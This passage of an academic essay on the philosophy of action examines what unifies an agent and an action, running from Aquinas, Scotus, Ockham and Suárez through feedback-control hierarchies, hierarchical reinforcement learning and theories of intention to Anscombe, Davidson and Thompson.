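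This is an attractive proposal about animals but a strained reading of article 2, because Aquinas says there that animals cannot command "in any way" and allows the word only as a loose name for motion. He could admit that a nutcracker's search for seeds is flexible without calling it a command. But the more flexible the search turns out to be, the less plausible it is that all the ordering of means to ends was done for the bird in advance.

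### One soul

A sheep is one animal although nothing in it commands, and a man is still one man while he sleeps and gives no commands. Aquinas therefore needs an account of the agent's unity that does not rely on command, and he gives it in question 76 of the First Part of the *Summa*, on the union of soul and body.

For Aquinas, a soul is the form that makes a body a living body of a certain kind. Some philosophers had said that a human being has three souls, one for growth and nutrition, one for sensation and one for thought. Aquinas argues in article 3 that there is only one, because a thing's form gives it both its being and its unity. If a man were alive through one form, an animal through a second and human through a third, he would not be one thing without qualification.

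Aquinas also asks, following Aristotle's *De Anima*, what would hold several souls together. It could not be the body, since the soul holds the body together, as we can see when a dead body decays. Anyone who hopes to unify an agent by adding a director faces the same question, because the director and the processes it directs must already belong together in some way.

Aquinas holds that the one human soul has the powers of a plant's soul and an animal's soul, as well as the power of reason. He compares it to a pentagon, which contains a four-sided figure without being two figures.

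Article 4 extends the argument from souls to forms of any kind. A substantial form makes a thing exist as the thing it is, whereas an accidental form, such as heat, modifies something that already exists. If the body already had a substantial form of its own, the soul would only modify it, as heat modifies iron, so gaining a soul would not be coming into existence and losing it would not be dying.

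Finley (2019), in *Man more Animal than Anything*, explains the kind of unity Aquinas has in mind by comparing a living thing with a diamond. If a diamond is cut in two, each half is a diamond, so it was only by circumstance that there was one stone rather than two. Half a dog is not a dog, since a dog's parts are what they are because of the whole and work for the whole. The dog has this unity whether it is chasing a squirrel or asleep.

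### The argument from hindrance

Article 3 also contains an argument from experience. Aquinas observes that when one operation of the soul is intense, it hinders another. A man with a raging toothache cannot do geometry, and a woman deep in an argument may not notice that she is hungry. Aquinas says this could not happen unless the source of the operations were one in essence. If pain and geometry came from two separate souls, the pain should not interfere with the geometry.

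Operations in one body do hinder each other, but it does not follow that they belong to one soul. Two households on one water pipe hinder each other whenever both run a bath, yet they remain two households. Two souls in one body could likewise compete for its blood, its nerves or the use of its eyes. Hindrance shows that the operations share a limited resource, which may be much less than a form.

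Aquinas could answer that two souls would have no single body to share, since a body gets its unity from its soul. But that is the conclusion of his first argument, so the argument from hindrance adds little independent support. The argument from hindrance works better as a reply to someone who already accepts that there is one soul but doubts that its powers are closely connected.

### The corpse and the divided mind

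Two Franciscans of the following generations thought that one substantial form was not enough. John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, argued that when the soul departs at death, the body is still there, with the same shape, colour and scars. If the soul was its only substantial form, a new form must have replaced it at that moment, and the scars on the corpse are strictly not the dead man's scars. It would also be odd for such different causes of death to produce the same sort of form. Scotus thought it simpler to say that the body had its own form all along, a "form of corporeity", which the soul completed and which remains for a while after the soul departs.

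Unlike Scotus, William of Ockham held in the early fourteenth century that a person has more than one soul. He argued that contraries cannot exist in the same subject at the same time, and that wanting a thing and rejecting it are contraries. Yet a person can crave a second slice of cake with her senses while rejecting it with her will. Ockham concluded that the craving and the rejection must belong to different subjects, and therefore that the sensitive soul is really distinct from the intellectual soul.

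Ockham therefore starts from the same kind of experience as Aquinas, friction within a person, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Each inference depends on a claim about the soul's powers. Aquinas holds that the powers are really distinct from the soul that has them, so the craving can be in one power and the rejection in another power of the same soul. Ockham does not make this distinction for the intellectual soul, so he needs a second soul. Finley, who follows Aquinas, says that people feel the tension so acutely because it lies within one soul. That fits the experience well, since someone else's craving for cake doesn't trouble me, but it doesn't refute Ockham, who can say that his two souls belong to one person.

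Aquinas would object that several substantial forms make several things, united at best as citizens are in a people. Scotus answered that a whole can have one total being that includes the partial beings of its components, and that within it a lower form is disposed to be completed by a higher one. On this view, a human being is a unified whole because its forms are rightly ordered, and Aquinas was wrong to think that order can produce only the loose unity of a people.

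If Scotus and Ockham are right, the unity of a single agent has to depend more on unity of order. Ockham's version also makes political rule over the passions less of a metaphor, because the appetite that the will restrains comes from a different soul. Even so, neither philosopher says that *commanding* makes the parts one, and the sensitive soul is part of the person even when she gives in to it.

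### Suárez does away with the command

Suárez attacked a different part of the theory, denying that reason issues a command between choice and execution. He still accepted choice, execution and a single soul in which the powers have their root. He had a great deal in common with the theory's defenders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francisco Suárez* (2014) reports 1,008 references to Aquinas in his *Metaphysical Disputations* alone.

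Suárez made his case in *De legibus*, a treatise on law published in 1612. Davitt (1951) summarises it from an opponent's standpoint in *The Nature of Law*. Suárez held that a command of reason after choice is unnecessary and even impossible, for two reasons. First, the power that carries out the choice is blind. An arm cannot perceive the force of a command, so reason cannot direct it by commanding it. Second, the intellect's role is to propose an object to the will, and the will sets the other powers to work. He concluded that choice both starts and directs the movement, and that if we keep the word "command", we should use it for the choice.

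Suárez had not always thought so. Davitt notes that Suárez, in lectures he began at Rome in 1581, allowed that a further judgment after choice directs the execution, and seemed willing to call it a command. By the time he wrote on law, he had another reason to reject such a command. He defined law as an act of will by which a superior intends to oblige an inferior. If reason commanded after choice in each person, one might expect it to do so in a lawgiver too, and law would then be an act of reason, as Aquinas had said.

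The first reason, that the arm cannot perceive instructions, is the weaker one. A carpenter's saw cannot perceive them either, yet it cuts where he guides it. Aquinas says that the intellect understands on behalf of all the powers, so the arm does not have to. For Aquinas, the man commands himself and then moves his arm. Suárez could reply that a man who has just chosen to swing the stick does not need to tell himself to swing it.

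Thomists answer that choosing and directing have different objects. Choice settles whether to do this thing or that. Direction puts what one has chosen into order so that one can do it, and only the intellect can put things in order. A person may also choose long before she acts. If the woman decides at noon to make tea at four, that decision is not enough to get her out of her chair at four. She has to see then that it is time to act and that the kettle comes first. Thomists add that people, unlike billiard balls, move because they see the point of what they are doing, and that command keeps this point in view while they act.

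This seems right about the need for guidance after choice, but it is less clear that the guidance must be a distinct act with force of its own. In *Law, Knowledge and Action in Suárez*, González Ginocchio (2017) writes that for Suárez the intellect leads in representing and the will in motivating, and that the will cannot decide on a course the intellect has not suggested. Suárez could therefore accept that the woman thinks clearly about kettles at four o'clock and deny only that the thought moves her. His objection counts against command as an extra push between choice and movement, but it does not show that choice can do without thought once the action is under way.

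### What is left of one action

The argument of article 4 could survive even if Suárez is right that nobody issues commands to herself. It requires a higher act that stands to the movement as form to matter, and the will's applying the arm to its work, as Suárez describes it, looks very like what Aquinas calls use. On Löwe's interpretation, use was already the form. The man's swing at the walnut branch would then be one act with his applying his arm to it, and the account would keep its structure without the stage of command.

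Another part of Suárez's philosophy poses a more serious problem for the idea of a command. As *Suárez on the Will as a Two-Way Power* (2026) explains, he denied that the powers of the soul act on one another as efficient causes, which produce a change by acting on something. Each power produces only its own acts. When a person sees a thing and then thinks about it, her seeing is the occasion for the thought but does not produce it. The two powers are coordinated because both are rooted in one soul.

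Suárez used this model chiefly to protect freedom. Suppose someone judges that she ought to give a beggar some money, and no contrary judgment or passion stands in the way. On Suárez's view, she can still decline. Her intellect has presented a good that attracts her will, but because the good is limited, it does not compel her. The intellect and the will, at least, are coordinated without one driving the other.

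In Davitt's summary, the will applies the other powers to action, so it is unclear how far Suárez meant the model to extend. If it extends to the limbs, article 4 loses its fourth step, in which the lower power acts because the higher power moves it. The choice to swing and the swing would then be two coordinated acts, joined by the soul they both come from.

Coming from the same soul cannot be enough to make the steps of making tea one action, because the woman's digestion comes from the same soul as her pouring, and so does the anger she is trying to hide. A Suarezian has to add that the pouring belongs to the tea-making because it carries out her choice, and the digestion and the anger do not. But she may make several choices. Suppose the telephone rings, and she considers leaving the tea, then decides to go back to it. If each choice made a separate action, she would have begun a second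 one when she returned to the kettle. It is more natural to say she went on with the first, because she was still boiling the water for the same reason.

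## Modern hierarchies: control loops, options and layered intentions

The modern case for a hierarchy of control starts from the idea that brains contain stacks of devices like thermostats. A second device can control a thermostat by turning its dial, and a third can control the second in the same way. None of these devices has to understand an order, so this kind of control avoids Suárez's objection that reason cannot command an arm because an arm cannot understand one.

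### Hammering a nail

Psychologists needed something of the kind because their theories of knowledge did not explain movement. Edward Tolman had argued that a rat learns a maze by building a map of it in its brain. Edwin Guthrie complained that this explained what the rat knew but not what it would do, so the rat was "left buried in thought". In *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) accept that a hungry rat with a perfect map still needs something to get it from knowing where the food is to running there.

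Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed that behaviour consists of test, operate, test, exit (TOTE) units. They meant these units to replace the reflex arc, in which a stimulus sets off a response and nothing checks the result. Their best-known example is hammering. A carpenter checks whether a nail's head sticks up. If it does, he hammers and checks again. Once the head is flush, he stops, and control passes to another unit, perhaps one for picking up the next nail.

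Hammering contains smaller units. One checks whether the hammer is raised and lifts it if it isn't, and another checks whether it is down and swings it if it isn't. When the carpenter works, these units and the check on the nail produce a single sequence of events: the nail is up, the hammer is down, lift, the hammer is up, strike, the hammer is down, the nail is still up, lift. The sequence has no levels, but the control that produces it does, because only the check on the nail determines whether he carries on. Without that check, he would keep lifting and striking after the nail was flush.

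The upper level of a plan can contain very little detail. In *Images and Plans*, someone brushing his teeth decides to answer his letters after lunch. He doesn't need to plan how to find a stamp or seal the envelope until he gets to those steps.

In the hammering example, "control" means which instruction runs next, as it does in computer programming. The check on the nail starts and stops the smaller units but never changes what counts as "hammer up". A carpenter working under a low shelf needs a shorter backswing, which requires an upper level that can adjust the lower level's target.

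### Loops that set each other's targets

William Powers built a theory of behaviour around that kind of adjustment. Powers (1989) collects his papers on it, beginning with "A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior". Robertson and Powers summarise the model as the control of perception by negative-feedback loops arranged in a hierarchy.

A negative-feedback loop counteracts any departure from its target. It subtracts a reading *p* of some quantity from the target *r* to get an error, *e* = *r* − *p*, and produces an output that depends on the error and tends to shrink it. At the bottom of the hierarchy, the output drives muscles. At every higher level, a loop's output is the target of a loop below. A higher loop therefore sets the reading that the lower loop must reach, and leaves the lower loop to produce whatever movement is needed to reach it.

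Suppose the woman pouring tea has two such loops. The upper one keeps the tea flowing at 20 millilitres per second by setting a target for the tilt of the pot. The lower one keeps the pot at that tilt by adjusting the push of her wrist. We measure tilt from the point where tea begins to run. Each degree adds 2 millilitres per second, so the target is 10 degrees. Every twentieth of a second, the lower loop changes the push enough to halve the remaining error in tilt. The upper loop measures the flow only twice a second and raises the tilt target by half a degree for every millilitre per second that is missing.

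Just after the upper loop takes a reading, her visitor leans on her arm, knocking the pot back by 8 degrees, and keeps leaning.

| Seconds after the push | Tilt (degrees) | Flow (ml per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 9.99 | 19.98 |

When the upper loop takes its next reading, the flow is only about 0.02 millilitres per second too low, so the tilt target stays within a hundredth of a degree of 10 degrees. About 1.6 millilitres less tea has reached the cup. Her wrist is now pushing harder to hold the same tilt, so a recording of her muscle activity would show a large change, even though the tea is flowing almost exactly as before.

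A different disturbance does reach the upper loop. Suppose that as the pot empties, each degree of tilt comes to give only 1 millilitre per second. The pot is still at 10 degrees, so the lower loop has no error, but the flow has halved. The upper loop raises the tilt target to 15 degrees, then to 17.5, then to 18.75, and so on toward 20. The lower loop carries out each change without measuring the flow.

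This division of labour works only if higher loops are slower than the loops they direct. Otherwise, they correct errors that the lower loops are already removing. If the upper loop had taken its reading at the moment of the push, it would have measured a flow 16 millilitres per second too low and raised the target to 18 degrees. Half a second later, with the lower loop working perfectly, tea would have been pouring out at nearly 36 millilitres per second.

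People do make low-level corrections of this kind. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) describes a 1991 experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod in which people reached for a target that jumped to a new position while their hands were moving. They redirected their reach easily, but they did not become aware that the target had moved until almost half a second after the jump, and they were unaware of their own adjustments. This rules out correction by conscious decision, but an unconscious higher process might still have been involved.

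Nested loops give a strong reason to believe that one process can direct another without handling its details, but less reason to believe that a single process directs all the others. In Powers's scheme each level contains many loops, and several may contribute to the target of one loop below. If one requires a tilt of 10 degrees and another requires 20, the pot may settle somewhere between, leaving each with an error it cannot remove. Powers traced the targets at the top to inherited requirements of the body, so his regress, like Aquinas's, ends in something the agent did not choose. Errors in meeting these requirements drive changes in the loops themselves.

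### Options and feudal managers

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies agents that learn from reward, a number that tells them how well they are doing. The simplest of these agents choose afresh at every step. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave them longer units of behaviour in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). They called such a unit an option and defined it by three things:

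- a start set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a stopping rule *β*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

One of their examples is a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. "Go to the east doorway" is an option whose start set is the room, whose policy steps toward the doorway and whose stopping rule ends the option on arrival. An agent chooses among options much as it would choose among single steps. If option *o* begins in state *s*, runs for *k* steps and ends in state *s′*, its value is

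*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*^(*k*−1)*r*ₖ + *γ*^*k* *V*(*s′*)].

Here the *r*s are the rewards along the way, *V*(*s′*) is the value of the best choice available on arrival, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and there are no rewards on the way, a doorway five steps away with a value of 10 on arrival is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. A doorway three steps away with a value of 7 on arrival is worth about 5.1, so the agent chooses the farther one.

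After two steps the chosen option is worth about 7.3, because only three steps remain. Suppose the agent has entered the start set of another option, which is worth 8.1 because it leads in one step to a place worth 9. An agent that always finishes what it starts would miss this better option. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent does at least as well if it drops an option whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing. So it is useful for a higher process to keep monitoring after it hands over control, as Frankfurt's coasting driver does when he never touches the wheel but is ready to.

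An option closely resembles a TOTE unit, except that its exit is probabilistic. As in the hammering example, the higher level can only choose among the behaviours it is given. In the four-rooms example, the researchers wrote the doorway options themselves.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton let both levels learn in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They divided a maze into large squares, and those into smaller ones. A manager at each level gave commands to the level below, such as to move east or to search the present square. The lower levels did not need the meanings of the commands built in, because they learned what each one required from the rewards their managers gave for carrying it out.

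Managers in this system hide their own reward from their workers. Suppose a manager orders a move east when the goal lies to the south. A worker that goes east is rewarded even though the order was a mistake, while one that goes south and happens to reach the goal gets nothing. This rule assigns the blame for a bad order to the manager that gave it, and it lets the worker learn how to go east without waiting to find out whether the order was right. If the goal later moves, that skill is still useful. Dayan and Hinton also hid information, so that a worker does not know the orders its manager has received, and a manager sees the maze only at the scale of its own squares. They found that the feudal system explored the maze more efficiently than an ordinary learner with one level.

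Feudal learning also has a drawback: an obedient worker cannot take a shortcut too fine to appear on its manager's coarser grid. Still, the system is a working model of direction in which the subordinate contributes skill and the superior supplies the end, much as Aquinas's carpenter supplies the end for his saw. Whether hierarchy makes trained agents perform well is a separate question, and neither of these papers is about how animals work.

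### Intentions at three levels

Unlike a worker in a maze, which has no reasons for going east, people usually have reasons for what they do. Elisabeth Pacherie's model, first published in full in 2008, describes a hierarchy of intentions that runs from those reasons down to the movements of the hand.

An old puzzle about causation was part of Pacherie's motive. A man intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved, emotion overcomes him and his knees give way. His intention has caused the movement he intended, yet he did not kneel on purpose. Pacherie suggested that many such cases lack an intention at the level of movement, which here would have guided the man's legs.

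Her model distinguishes distal, proximal and motor intentions. When the woman decides at noon to make tea at four, she forms a distal intention. It settles whether to make tea, prompts her to plan how, and must be consistent with her beliefs and her other plans. At four she forms a proximal intention, which ties the plan to this kettle and this tap and starts her moving. As she reaches, motor intentions specify how her arm moves and her fingers open. Each kind can have levels within it. For instance, a distal intention to attend a conference leads to further intentions to book a room and pay the fee.

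The philosopher Michael Bratman held that an intention for the future is replaced by an intention for the present when the time comes to act. In Pacherie's account, distal, proximal and motor intentions all operate at once. As the woman makes tea, the distal intention keeps the action in line with her reasons, so that she stops if the visitor rings to say he isn't coming. The proximal intention adjusts the action to her surroundings, such as a cup too near the edge of the table. Motor intentions make the fine corrections, mostly automatically. They also reflect what she is going to do next, since people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down.

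Motor intentions are so far removed from reasoning that one may doubt whether they count as intentions. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of those Pacherie describes break the rules for intentions. An intention should be open to consciousness and should combine with a person's beliefs and other intentions, because otherwise nothing would keep it consistent with them. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the hierarchy keeps them consistent, because proximal intentions constrain which motor intentions a person forms and monitoring at three levels normally catches any mismatch. This accounts for the consistency, but only by giving up the idea that each intention takes part in the person's reasoning. The neuroscientists' term "motor representation" is therefore safer for the bottom level.

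The 2019 revision also changes what the bottom level can draw on. What a person knows about an object can affect how they grip it. McIntosh and Lashley showed this using two British brands of matchbox, one 25 per cent larger than the other, and replicas of each brand in the other's size. When people reached for a box of the larger brand shrunk to the smaller size, they opened their hands wider than for an ordinary box of that size. The result counts against a common view based on the work of Milner and Goodale, who divided vision into two pathways in the brain, one for conscious perception and one for guiding action. Many researchers took the action pathway to be largely cut off from what a person knows, in which case the larger purpose of a grasp could hardly shape the grip.

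Mylopoulos and Pacherie also deny that a higher intention settles the content of the lower one. Intending to pick up a cup leaves open the grip, the force and the angle of approach. The intention narrows the range of suitable movements, partly by steering attention, and perception of the particular cup settles the remaining details. This control is looser than in the pouring example, where the upper loop fixed the lower loop's target exactly and left open only the means. The intention still directs the movement, because the range would be different if the agent intended something else.

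### The interface problem

The pouring example was also simple because both loops used numbers, and 10 degrees meant the same in both. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that a person's intentions and motor representations have no such common format.

Their argument depends on the difference between content and format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can both give the route to the station, and so have the same content, but their formats differ, which affects what one can easily do with them. It is easier to count the river crossings on the map, while the directions can state things that no map can show, such as that no mountain could have an inaccessible summit.

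On this view, intentions have a propositional format, as sentences do, so they can serve as premises and conclusions in reasoning. The format also allows someone to intend to cross seven different bridges in two days without having picked any of them.

Motor representations have their own format, and the evidence for this comes largely from studies of imagination. Imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it. People asked whether a picture shows a left or a right hand do worse when the hand's position would be awkward to adopt, but there is no such effect when they judge rotated letters. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which impairs motor representation, do not show this difference between hands and letters. A person can think about grasping something across a field but cannot imagine the feel of reaching it from where she stands. The body's limits seem to be built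 into motor representations but not into ordinary thoughts about action.

Motor representations nonetheless concern outcomes as well as muscle movements. Grasping an object with ordinary pliers requires closing the hand, while reverse pliers require opening it. Some of the brain activity involved correlates with grasping, whichever way the fingers move. So when a person acts, she may represent what she is trying to bring about in two different formats.

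Butterfill and Sinigaglia imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge him into freezing water. A lever is on his right and a button is on his left. He decides that the lever offers the better chance and intends to pull it. His arm then reaches for the lever rather than the button, which is surely no accident. The interface problem is to explain why what he intends so regularly matches what his motor system represents.

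A common cause won't explain why an intention and a motor representation match, since seeing a lever does not force anyone to intend to pull it or to start reaching. The intention may instead cause a motor representation with a suitable content, but then something must translate the intention's content into the motor format. Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that nobody knows anything about such a translation, including how to investigate it.

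### Four answers

Their own answer requires no translation. A traveller who points at a line on a map and says "Follow this route!" picks out the whole route without describing it, because the map shows it. In the same way, a person imagining a delicate grasp may find a good way to do it and think "Do that!" Her intention is propositional, but the motor representation determines which action "that" refers to. She needs experience of the action to acquire the concept, but can afterwards use it without rehearsing.

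Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that if a person's intention defers to the motor representation for grasping and not the one for releasing, something must already have matched the intention to that representation, and this match is what needed explaining. The objection seems right about a first attempt at an action. It is weaker once experience has linked the concept of the action to the movement, but then that link explains the match and deference adds little.

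Mylopoulos and Pacherie's preferred answer starts from such ties. A fan who has never skated may know exactly what a triple salchow is, but a skater who can do the jump has a different concept of it, which comes from her own performances. Mylopoulos and Pacherie call this an executable action concept. Using it in a proximal intention activates a motor schema, a stored outline of the action with some values left blank. For a reach, the blanks include the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angle of the elbow. Attention picks out the target, and the motor system fills in the blanks.

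Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, finds that the old problem recurs between the concept and the schema, since the concept belongs to reasoning, the schema belongs to movement, and their connection still needs explaining. He adds that saying attention fills in the blanks describes the step without explaining it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie can answer that learning connects the two. Feudal learning is a modest precedent, since a worker learns to act correctly on a signal that initially had no meaning for it. But as Christensen (2020) points out in *The skill of translating thought into action*, association can only join items that already exist, whereas skilled people fluently perform actions that are new to them. A pianist, for example, can sight-read an unfamiliar piece.

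Shepherd proposes that an intention for the present can have a propositional and a motor format at once. The propositional side takes part in reasoning, and the motor side passes directly into the control of movement. His evidence comes from experiments in which people steer a cursor toward a target without seeing their hands, while the cursor moves at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. When Mazzoni and Krakauer told people about the rotation and gave them a neighbouring target to aim at, they hit the proper target at once but began to miss over the following trials. The cursor was not going where they aimed, so their motor systems adapted to remove the discrepancy, even though the strategy depended on it. When Taylor and Ivry gave people 320 trials instead of 80, the extra practice let them learn to shift their aim against the drift, and their errors almost disappeared.

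In terms of the pouring example, the lower process removed its own error but created one at the level above, which the higher process then removed by changing the target. This is good evidence for two levels with different errors. Day and colleagues found that adaptation was greatest around the direction a person aimed in most often and decreased with distance from it. Shepherd takes this to show that a conscious intention sets the point around which the motor system learns, so the intention must specify the aim in a form that the motor system can use.

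The experiments may show less than that, since Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that two closely coordinated states with different formats would produce the same results. A single intention with two formats may also move the interface inside the intention, where something must still make the two sides agree. Shepherd accepts that some conversion happens there, and says that all of cognitive science faces the problem of combining different kinds of representation. That is fair, but the problem still needs a solution, and as Christensen notes, once Shepherd allows conversion it is unclear why an intention needs a motor format at all.

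Christensen would lift the ban on translation. If nothing is known about a process, that is a reason to investigate it, and researchers on motor control have long assumed that translation occurs. The translation he has in mind only has to produce a related content suited to the level below, as when "take a sip" leads to a reach of a certain length. It need not preserve meaning the way a translation from French does.

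He also doubts that thought stops where movement begins. He describes four interacting systems, for general reasoning, for acting in a situation, for planning movements using what a person knows, and for fast control outside awareness. A patient known as DF, with damage to the visual pathway for conscious perception, often grasped everyday objects by the wrong part, though her grip itself was normal. Weigelt and colleagues had people open drawers and turn over cups while memorising letters hidden underneath, and found that handling the objects interfered with memorising the letters. Both results suggest that planning movements draws on the same resources as conscious thought. If the levels overlap this much, messages between them do not cross a single boundary.

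To explain how the levels come to be linked, Christensen appeals to rules built into the brain's plasticity, which construct systems of representation and connect them as learning requires. He cites experiments that rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region took on some of the organisation of visual cortex, and the ferrets responded to the signals as things seen. But the experiments concern one kind of sensory input replacing another, which is very different from a thought about a lever turning into a reach. Christensen left the detailed account for a later paper, so he describes what sort of mechanism to look for more than how it works.

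Even so, his approach looks the most promising, because it can include what the others get right. Practised actions may well depend on learned ties, and mental rehearsal may help to form those ties. The four answers differ on how intentions direct movements, such as the man on the wheel reaching for the lever he chose, but none gives a reason to doubt that they do.

### Slips and the anarchic hand

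Direction is easier to see when it fails. In the 1970s the psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their slips, occasions when they did something they didn't mean to do. One man was walking through his back porch to get his car from the garage when he stopped and put on his rubber boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden.

His distal intention was still to fetch the car, and he put on the boots correctly. He went wrong in the choice of routine at the porch, where two familiar routines meet. Reason thought that many slips happen when people fail to check their progress at such a point. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the man operated without the test. Diaries contain only the slips that people notice, so they can't be used to establish how common such failures are, but they do show that a person can smoothly carry out a routine with several steps toward an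 end they don't have at the time.

People can also deliberately let their surroundings control what they do. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report that someone who plans "if I pass the postbox, I'll post the letter" is more likely to post it than someone who only intends to, because seeing the postbox triggers the action. As in the porch, the risk is that the cue will trigger the action when something the person hasn't noticed makes it a bad idea.

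People usually stop an unintended action once they notice it, but noticing doesn't help in anarchic hand, a rare condition that can follow brain damage. Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues described taking a patient, Mrs GP, out to dinner with her family. To her dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her further, it grabbed her brother's ice cream. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell on the floor in the struggle.

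The movements of Mrs GP's left hand had a goal and were skilful enough to reach it. She retained all the control that a grasp requires, from finding the object to closing the fingers. The movements were still not her actions in Frankfurt's sense, because she was not guiding them. Her case therefore supports the idea that direction from above the level of the grasp makes a reach the person's own, but counts against the idea that a reach needs such direction to have a goal.

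The condition usually involves damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in or near the supplementary motor area, and often to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. According to one influential explanation, this area supports actions that a person starts for her own purposes and holds back responses to objects in view, so those responses go ahead when it is damaged. Unlike a carpenter's saw, which lies still until he picks it up, a hand may be ready to reach for whatever is near it, and a good part of directing it may be restraining it. The explanation fits hands that seize food and ice cream. It does not show that the damaged area is the director, because losing something that only restrained the hand could also let these responses go ahead.

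Mrs GP could still oppose her left hand, but only from outside, by using her right hand on it. Although the left hand was her own, she acted on it the way the officer acts on the soldier when he forces the soldier's finger against the trigger.

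## One action because of one order of reasons

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The question still applies if the person answers "No particular reason", but not if the answer is "I didn't know I was doing that". Mrs GP and the man who put on his gardening boots would both have rejected the question. If someone had asked Mrs GP why she was taking her brother's ice cream, she could have said only that she wasn't taking it, her hand was. The man would have said that he hadn't noticed what he was doing.

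Anscombe's question also leads to an account of unity of action that does without a director and relies on the agent's ends instead.

### The man at the pump

A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the source and that the people inside are leaders of a murderous regime. As his arm goes up and down, it throws a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. He is moving his arm to operate the pump, operating the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishing the water supply to poison the inhabitants.

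So there are four descriptions of what he is doing, and each after the first answers "Why?" asked of the one before:

- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: operating the pump
- C: replenishing the water supply
- D: poisoning the inhabitants

Anscombe argues that the man at the pump is performing one action, not four. With his fingers round the handle, moving his arm (A) *is* operating the pump (B). Because the pump is connected to the house and the water is poisoned, it is also replenishing the supply (C) and poisoning the household (D), so he has nothing further to do in order to do D. Anscombe says we can speak of four intentions or of one, since D is the intention with which he does A, B and C. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* gives a simpler case, in which a man saws a plank that belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

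The order leaves out many true descriptions of what the man is doing. He is casting a shadow, for example, but he isn't moving his arm in order to cast it. The order also has an upper limit. If we ask why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he may say that better people will then come to power. That is his aim, but he isn't yet bringing them to power, whereas he is already pumping. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes this as the point where the questions and answers go beyond what is happening now, and the answers give only the intention with which he acts. A hierarchy of ends can therefore extend further than the action it unifies.

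A second man could pump the same water knowing that it is poisoned, but say that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his usual job. His movements and the resulting deaths would be the same as the first man's, but his order of reasons would stop at C. He cannot make this true just by saying so, however. Anscombe argues that if the poisoner had hired him for this task, he could not disown pumping poisoned water, because that would be what he was paid to do.

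Neither man has to think through the steps as he pumps. Such reasoning, set out in full, describes an order in what someone does. Anscombe thinks it is absurd to treat it as a record of what goes on in his mind.

### One event, or a whole with parts

Donald Davidson also counted the pumping as one action, but for a different reason. He held that an action is an event, so a man who alerts a burglar by turning on a light has made a single movement that can be described in several ways. He concluded that we never do more than move our bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports.

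Reasons therefore do less to unify an action in Davidson's account than in Anscombe's. The man did not mean to alert anyone, so alerting the burglar has no place in his order of reasons, but it is the same event as what he did intentionally. Reasons make that event an action. A desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the movement, and the movement is intentional under the descriptions they explain.

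The pump example supports Davidson as much as it supports the idea that reasons unify. Anscombe's argument that there is one action relies on A being the same thing as B, C and D in the circumstances, and that could be true of a single event whatever the man's reasons were. Making tea is a harder case because filling the kettle and pouring from the pot are different events. Davidson could treat tea-making as a long event made up of shorter ones, but the woman's wrist also jerks away from the steam during those ten minutes, so something has to determine which short events are parts of the long one.

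In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson uses reasons to determine what belongs to an action. People often explain one action by another, as in "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette." The larger action explains the smaller one and includes it as a part. The woman's pouring belongs to her tea-making because she is pouring *because* she is making tea, but the jerk can't be explained this way. The steps need not serve one another directly. She may warm the pot with one hand and reach for the tea leaves with the other, doing both because she is making tea.

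Making an omelette can explain breaking an egg before there is any omelette, because the larger action is already under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man pumping water. "I am moving the lever because I am pumping water" makes sense, but "I have moved the lever because I have pumped the water" sounds as though he were keeping a promise. A process can be under way even if it never finishes, as when someone is crossing a street but never reaches the other side.

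A process can also continue through gaps. The woman is still making tea when she stands at the window doing nothing while the kettle heats. This accounts for the telephone call better than counting her choices did. She makes a new decision to go back to the kettle, but what she does before and after the call is part of the same process of making tea.

Thompson goes further and argues that every intentional action has parts of this kind. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone along a path also pushes it along the first half, and she does so because she is pushing it the whole way. The same holds for the first quarter and the first eighth, so there is no smallest action.

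That seems too strong. In the reaching experiment described by Mylopoulos and Pacherie, people redirected their hands before they knew that the target had moved. They could have said why they were reaching, but not why they changed direction at that instant. The correction was still part of the reach. At that scale, the control of the hand, rather than an order of reasons the agent could give, has to explain why one movement goes with another.

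### Plato's city and Korsgaard's constitution

Anscombe and Thompson start with a single agent who has reasons. Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), asks what makes that agent a single agent and finds the answer in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*.

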